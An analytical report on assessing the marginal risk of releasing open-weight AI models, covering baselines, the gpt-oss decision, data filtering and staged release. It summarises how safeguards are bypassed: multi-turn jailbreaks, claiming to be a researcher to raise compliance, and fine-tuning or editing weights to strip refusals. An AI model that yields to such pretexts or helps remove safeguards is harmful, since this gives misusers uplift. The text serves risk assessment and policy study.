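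The safeguards of open-weight chat models are often easy to bypass with prompts too. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight of these models. Single adversarial prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average, and conversations over several turns 64%. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 26% for a small Gemma 3 model to 93% for Mistral Large 2. A language model judged whether the attacks succeeded, and some successes, such as revealing hidden instructions, wouldn't help anyone cause harm. But a persistent user can evidently get many answers from an unmodified chat model, which retains all the ability its developer trained into it.

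In the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to counter terrorists' use of technology, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed. Each test consisted of one request and one answer, with no follow-up or jailbreak. Every request came in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

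Almost one-third of the answers gave meaningful uplift, which the organization defined as help beyond what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. It set that baseline by having software run the equivalent web searches and collect the results. Models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged.

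Two of the 27 models were stripped versions that other people had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two can't account for most of the headline result. Even if every one of their answers counted as uplift, the uplift rate for the other 25 would still be more than a quarter, assuming each model gave about the same number of answers.

The benchmark improves on a plain compliance rate because it compares answers with what a web search would find. However, nobody tried to use the answers, and the comparison didn't include older unaligned models or base models. A stripped 2023 model might also have given some of the answers that beat a web search, especially on subjects such as planning that don't require specialist knowledge. Nine models gave technically accurate, actionable details about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and an older model seems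 less likely to match those.

Tech Against Terrorism also claims that the safeguards of all open-weight models can probably be removed, and that releasing a capable one could therefore be catastrophically irreversible. Research on models from Llama 2 to gpt-oss supports the claim that safeguards can be removed. That claim is an extrapolation for the largest new models, and the organization acknowledges that removal is uncertain at that scale and can damage performance. It wants developers to try stripping their own models before release and publish the results.

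## Which baseline a marginal-risk assessment should use

A developer that strips its own chat model before release, as Tech Against Terrorism recommends, could compare the stripped model with the refusing chat model, the new base model, the best open model already available, a closed model or a search engine. The measured difference depends heavily on which it chooses, and people who disagree about open weights have often had different comparisons in mind.

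### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security, where assessors list the threats to a system and the defenses it already has. Their version has six steps, which an assessor works through separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
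2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to that risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

The assessor sets the baseline by describing existing risks and defenses, then estimates how much risk open models add to it. A model that only repeats biology anyone can read on Wikipedia adds none. If email filters catch phishing messages regardless of who writes them, a model that writes more of them may add little.

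Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024 for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images in Photoshop, but once someone has shared a model tuned for the purpose, making them takes no skill. By the same reasoning, a base model that novices can't use well isn't a full substitute for a stripped chat model.

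The team also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. One of the six was the 2023 hackathon run by Gopal and colleagues, which the team found gave no evidence of marginal risk. The team adds that a study with gaps like this isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society.

The steps describe the baseline as the risk without open models. That suits the question of whether open weights in general add risk, but it fits a decision about one release in 2026 less well because thousands of open models are already available. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. An assessor could compare publishing a model's weights with offering the same model only through the developer's servers, but would then have to check how well the safeguards on those servers work.

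Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their steps don't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

### What governments and developers compare a release with

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, defined the baseline more narrowly. In July 2024, after a presidential order to study open models, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor them but not restrict them yet. According to NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, the background chapter of its report, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

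- It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable models with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future open models, over and above the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition exists because restrictions work best on models that aren't public yet. It also means the baseline includes a base model from last year but not one that belongs to the planned release.

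NTIA acknowledged that few risks could be assessed against all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and such studies can't measure in advance what the next model will add. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release. In its report, NTIA called the marginal risk from open models unclear for both weapons and cyberattacks. It suggested watching closed models for early warnings, since open models were likely to match them within months or years. AISI later estimated the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, so such a warning may not leave much time.

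The European Union uses comparisons for a different purpose. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can sign. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

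The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes another exemption, which lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to a model that already complies with the code. The developer shows this by comparing benchmark scores and features such as architecture, but developers rarely know these features of other companies' models in enough detail.

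Unlike a marginal-risk comparison, the EU's approach doesn't lower the standard when someone else has published a dangerous model, because the comparison model must itself have met the code's requirements. Risk could still rise gradually if a developer compares each model with its predecessor, unless every comparison goes back to a model that went through the full evaluation.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing an open-weight release with existing tools and closed models. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Under their framework, a release that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while simplified testing is enough for one well below them.

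A comparison with closed models can miss a large change in the harmful capability of models people can download. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on a test of harmful capability, the best open model 40 and a new open model 60. The new model might qualify for simplified testing because it scores well below the closed one, even though it raises the best open score by half. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can watch for misuse and block users. They also want developers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights.

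The main comparisons are as follows:

| Source | Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Existing technology and closed models, with other baselines allowed | Estimating what open models add |
| NTIA | Closed models, other technology, smaller models and open weights already public | Deciding which risks might justify restrictions |
| EU code of practice | A model that already complies with the code | Reducing a developer's duties |
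| Tse and colleagues | Existing tools and closed models | Deciding how much testing a release needs |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Its own danger threshold, its closed model o3 and three open models | Deciding whether to publish the weights |

None of these compares a release with its own base model. That comparison comes from the debate over stripping and addresses a narrower question.

### What stripping adds and what the release adds

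Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 on a test of harmful capability and put equal effort into trying to get the highest score from each. The best existing open model scores 40. A developer is about to publish a new base model and a chat model made from it. The base model scores 55 after tuning, and the chat model scores 60 after stripping.

Once the base model is public, stripping the chat model raises the score from 55 to 60, a gain of 5 points. The release as a whole raises it from 40 to 60, a gain of 20 points. Both figures are correct, but only the 20-point gain measures the effect of the developer's decision to release.

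The developer has four options, and with these scores their effects are easy to compare:

| What the developer publishes | Best score available to a misuser | Added to the existing 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| The base model only | 55 | 15 |
| The chat model only | 60 | 20 |
| Both models | 60 | 20 |

A useful rule is to include in the baseline only what will be available whatever the developer decides. This excludes a base model that comes out on the same day as the model being assessed, because the developer could have withheld it. For a new Kimi model, the baseline would include the base version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published earlier and can't withdraw.

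Developers could exploit this rule by publishing in installments. If the base model is released on Monday, it adds 15 points, and the chat model released on Friday adds only 5 because the base model is already public. A limit of 15 points per release would allow both, but would block them if they were released together. An assessor should therefore treat the release of models from the same pretraining run as one decision, at least if the developer planned to publish them all.

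The 5-point figure is still useful for judging what better refusal training would achieve. Suppose the developer made the chat model's refusals impossible to remove. If the base model were public, the best score available to a misuser would fall from 60 to 55. If the base model were private, it would fall to 40, the score of the best existing model. Publishing the base model would therefore cut the benefit of perfect refusals from 20 points to 5.

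Scores like these don't measure the probability of harm. If a task becomes feasible only at about 58 points, the 5 points from stripping matter more than the 15 from the base model. For bulk spam, even a 20-point improvement may change little, and a novice may get much less help from the base model than its score of 55 implies. Assessors therefore need separate comparisons for different tasks and for novices and experts.

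### Why a public base model doesn't make a release low-risk

People who think that stripping adds little sometimes go on to conclude that releasing the chat model carries little risk. Their argument has several premises, each of which someone could dispute:

- *The base model is public.* Many leading releases, including gpt-oss, have no public base model. If the developer publishes one with the chat model, it is public only because of the release under assessment.
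- *The base model can do what the stripped chat model can do.* This is well supported for recalling facts. It is less certain for reasoning and tool use, especially if the developer trained the chat model on a stronger model's outputs.
- *Misusers can get nearly as much out of the base model.* Experts who can check the results often could, and so could almost anyone on easy tasks. Novices would probably need someone else to publish a good tuned version, and even that might fall well short on long tasks with tools.
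- *If stripping adds little, the release adds little.* This doesn't follow, because the baseline has changed from the new base model to everything that existed before the release. In the example, stripping adds 5 points and the release adds 20.
- *A release that adds little is low-risk.* A small increase can still matter if many people use it, or if existing models already pose a serious risk.

Someone could accept the first three premises and agree that stripping adds little, but still think the release is dangerous. It is a mistake to use the small difference between the new base model and its stripped chat version to estimate how much harmful uplift the two add to the world.

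Critics of open weights can make the opposite mistake and overstate the effect of a release. Suppose that the released chat model scores 2 because it refuses nearly everything, and that stripping raises its score to 60. The 58-point increase is what Dombrowski and colleagues call the safety gap. But misusers could already get 40 points from an existing model, so the release adds 20. Attributing all 58 points to the release would nearly triple its true effect.

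### The problem of many small increases

Even a correct marginal-risk estimate can be misleading if every developer compares its model with the latest one. Suppose that five releases each score 4 points more than the one before, raising the best open score from 40 to 60. Each looks minor, but together they add as much as the single release in the example. In general, if s₀ is the starting score and sₙ is the score after n releases, the separate increases always add up to the whole change:

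(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Limiting each increase therefore does not limit the total. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of danger without any clear jump, and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically check whether the accumulated change calls for a different release threshold.

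When several companies release models, no single company determines the total uplift. Suppose the best available model scores 40, and two developers are each about to publish one that scores 60. Whichever publishes second adds nothing to the best available score. An unpublished model isn't an existing alternative, although each developer can argue that the other will publish anyway. If the second model arrives three months after the first, the first release raises the best available score by 20 points for those three months.

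Still, there is a good reason to count existing models. If a model that scores 60 is already public and equally easy to use, blocking another that scores 60 prevents hardly any harm, and researchers, businesses and people who defend computer systems lose whatever the new model would have offered them. Leaving out the existing model would overstate the harm that the new release enables. NTIA makes a related argument that assessing marginal risk helps avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

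This defense correctly describes the effect of a single release, but it doesn't show that the existing level of risk is acceptable. NTIA says that other systems being equally unsafe doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

It also works only if the existing model is an equal substitute. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs with 16. A model with the same test scores that needs a rack of servers is of little use to someone with a laptop. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared models only by their scores, although how easy a model is to run or tune and how often it makes up answers could also affect marginal risk.

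An assessor can address both concerns by reporting the increase over the best existing model, the increase since a fixed date, and the distance from a fixed danger threshold. The first measures what the release would change. The other two show whether a series of apparently harmless releases is approaching a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

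OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against both a threshold and existing open models. The threshold was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below that level even after training for harm. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology, the area where it was most capable, and concluded that the release would add little there.

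According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI put more emphasis on the comparison with existing technology than in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public. It compared the release as a whole with that technology. No gpt-oss base model was public, so OpenAI did not consider the difference between that base model and a stripped gpt-oss in its decision.

The baseline rose while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. The company first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. OpenAI says the results for these two confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had released the same model some weeks earlier, its contribution might have looked larger. Including the two rivals was reasonable, since both were public by the time of the release, but it shows that a developer's estimate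 of marginal risk can fall without any change to its own model.

No open model was consistently the best across the biology tests. OpenAI could still conclude that gpt-oss added little, because a malicious user can choose a different model for each task. The relevant baseline is the best score any existing model gets on a task, which may be higher than any one model's average.

The threshold also involves a comparison. As Wallace and colleagues describe it, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that enables them to create known biological threats. The definition doesn't specify which tools the novices would otherwise have. If assessors included the latest open models, the threshold would rise whenever those models improved, and many small increases could add up without any one of them crossing it. Assessors would avoid this if they compared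 the novices with people who have only the internet, or only the models available on a fixed date.

Outside experts mostly examined the threshold. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, says it intentionally limited its review to how OpenAI tested whether attackers could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level. OpenAI asked for recommendations, feasible within 14 business days, for drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and METR made 17. Because of its narrow scope, the review offers little independent support for OpenAI's claim that existing open models were nearly as capable.

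Because gpt-oss stayed below the threshold and also added little beyond existing models, OpenAI's decision doesn't show which consideration it would put first if the two conflicted. They may conflict in the future. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. Once another company has published such a model, a comparison with existing models would favor releasing a similar one, but a fixed threshold would rule it out.

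### Publishing only one of the models

The simplest change a developer can make is to withhold one of the models. Withholding the base model, as OpenAI did, gives no protection in the example, because the stripped chat model scores higher than the tuned base. It also prevents researchers from studying the base model or building on it. People have reported tuning the smaller gpt-oss model until it continued text much as a base model would, so outsiders may be able to get something similar even if the original is withheld.

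Withholding the base model would matter more if attackers couldn't easily remove a chat model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that the best current defenses last at most several hundred fine-tuning steps when independent testers attack them. If a defense did last, attackers could easily get around it by using a public base model. Publishing both the base and chat models may also make stripping slightly easier, since anyone can compare the two sets of weights to see what post-training changed, but stripping is already so easy that this hardly matters.

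A developer can instead publish the base model and keep the chat model on its own servers, which NTIA mentions as one form of partial openness. In the example, this reduces the addition from 20 points to 15. The reduction could be larger for long tasks that use tools, unless third parties supply the missing training through distillation.

### Testing both models before release

A developer can't know how much it would gain by withholding its chat model or its base model unless it tests both. Evaluators would strip the chat model, tune the base model with a similar amount of time and money, and compare both with existing open models prepared just as carefully. OpenAI prepared only its own model, so its comparison erred toward overstating the risk that model added. A developer that neglected its own base model would understate the added risk if the base model were more dangerous than the stripped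 chat model.

Such testing is rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. They add that most research on tamper resistance considers only fine-tuning, although attackers can also merge models, remove parameters or edit the weights directly. Fine-tuning is now so cheap that its cost is unlikely to justify leaving out the base model.

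Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also retest the affected parts after any material change to a model's training data, post-training methods, tools or form of release. For example, Z.AI says that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, so an assessor who had tested only their shared base model would have seen no difference between them.

### Filtering the training data

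Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data lowers the scores of both models. If the tuned base model's score in the example falls from 55 to 43 and the stripped chat model's from 60 to 48, stripping still adds 5 points, but the release now adds only 8. Measuring only the effect of stripping would therefore miss the benefit of filtering.

Once both models score below 40, the release adds nothing on that test, and further filtering gives no more protection because misusers would use the best existing model instead. That model might still be worse at other tasks, so the developer would need to check each kind of misuse separately.

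The evidence on filtering is mixed. Filtering had lasting effects in *Deep Ignorance*, but halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss had no clear effect. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for a whole field of science or engineering than for a narrow topic. Filtering may be hard to use in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A filtered model can also search for information that was removed from its training data. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without background knowledge would search less effectively, as human beginners do, but they know of no direct test of this in large models. Evaluators should therefore give filtered models a search tool before concluding that a release adds little. Developers have to decide before pretraining whether to filter the data, since filtering it later would mean training the model again.

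### Releasing in stages

A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and publish the weights later. This helps with the problem that NTIA described, because the developer can collect evidence while it can still change its plans. During this stage it could also let customers fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would usually leave customers' training data unrestricted, to see what people try to do with the model. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data, though they might wait for the weights instead.

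Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, selected security partners tested the model first, and then Z.AI offered access through its own servers. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues' framework recommends a restricted or staged release when risks are tolerable only with extra precautions, and no release when a model crosses one of the framework's limits for unacceptable harm.

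Staging mainly gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model finds, and gives the developer time to test the base model as well as the chat version. If the results are bad, the developer can still keep the weights private. Staging did not make GLM-5.3's refusals strong, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques. It also does not change what the weights can do once they are public. In the example, the release still adds 20 points unless the developer changes the model or other open models improve in the meantime.
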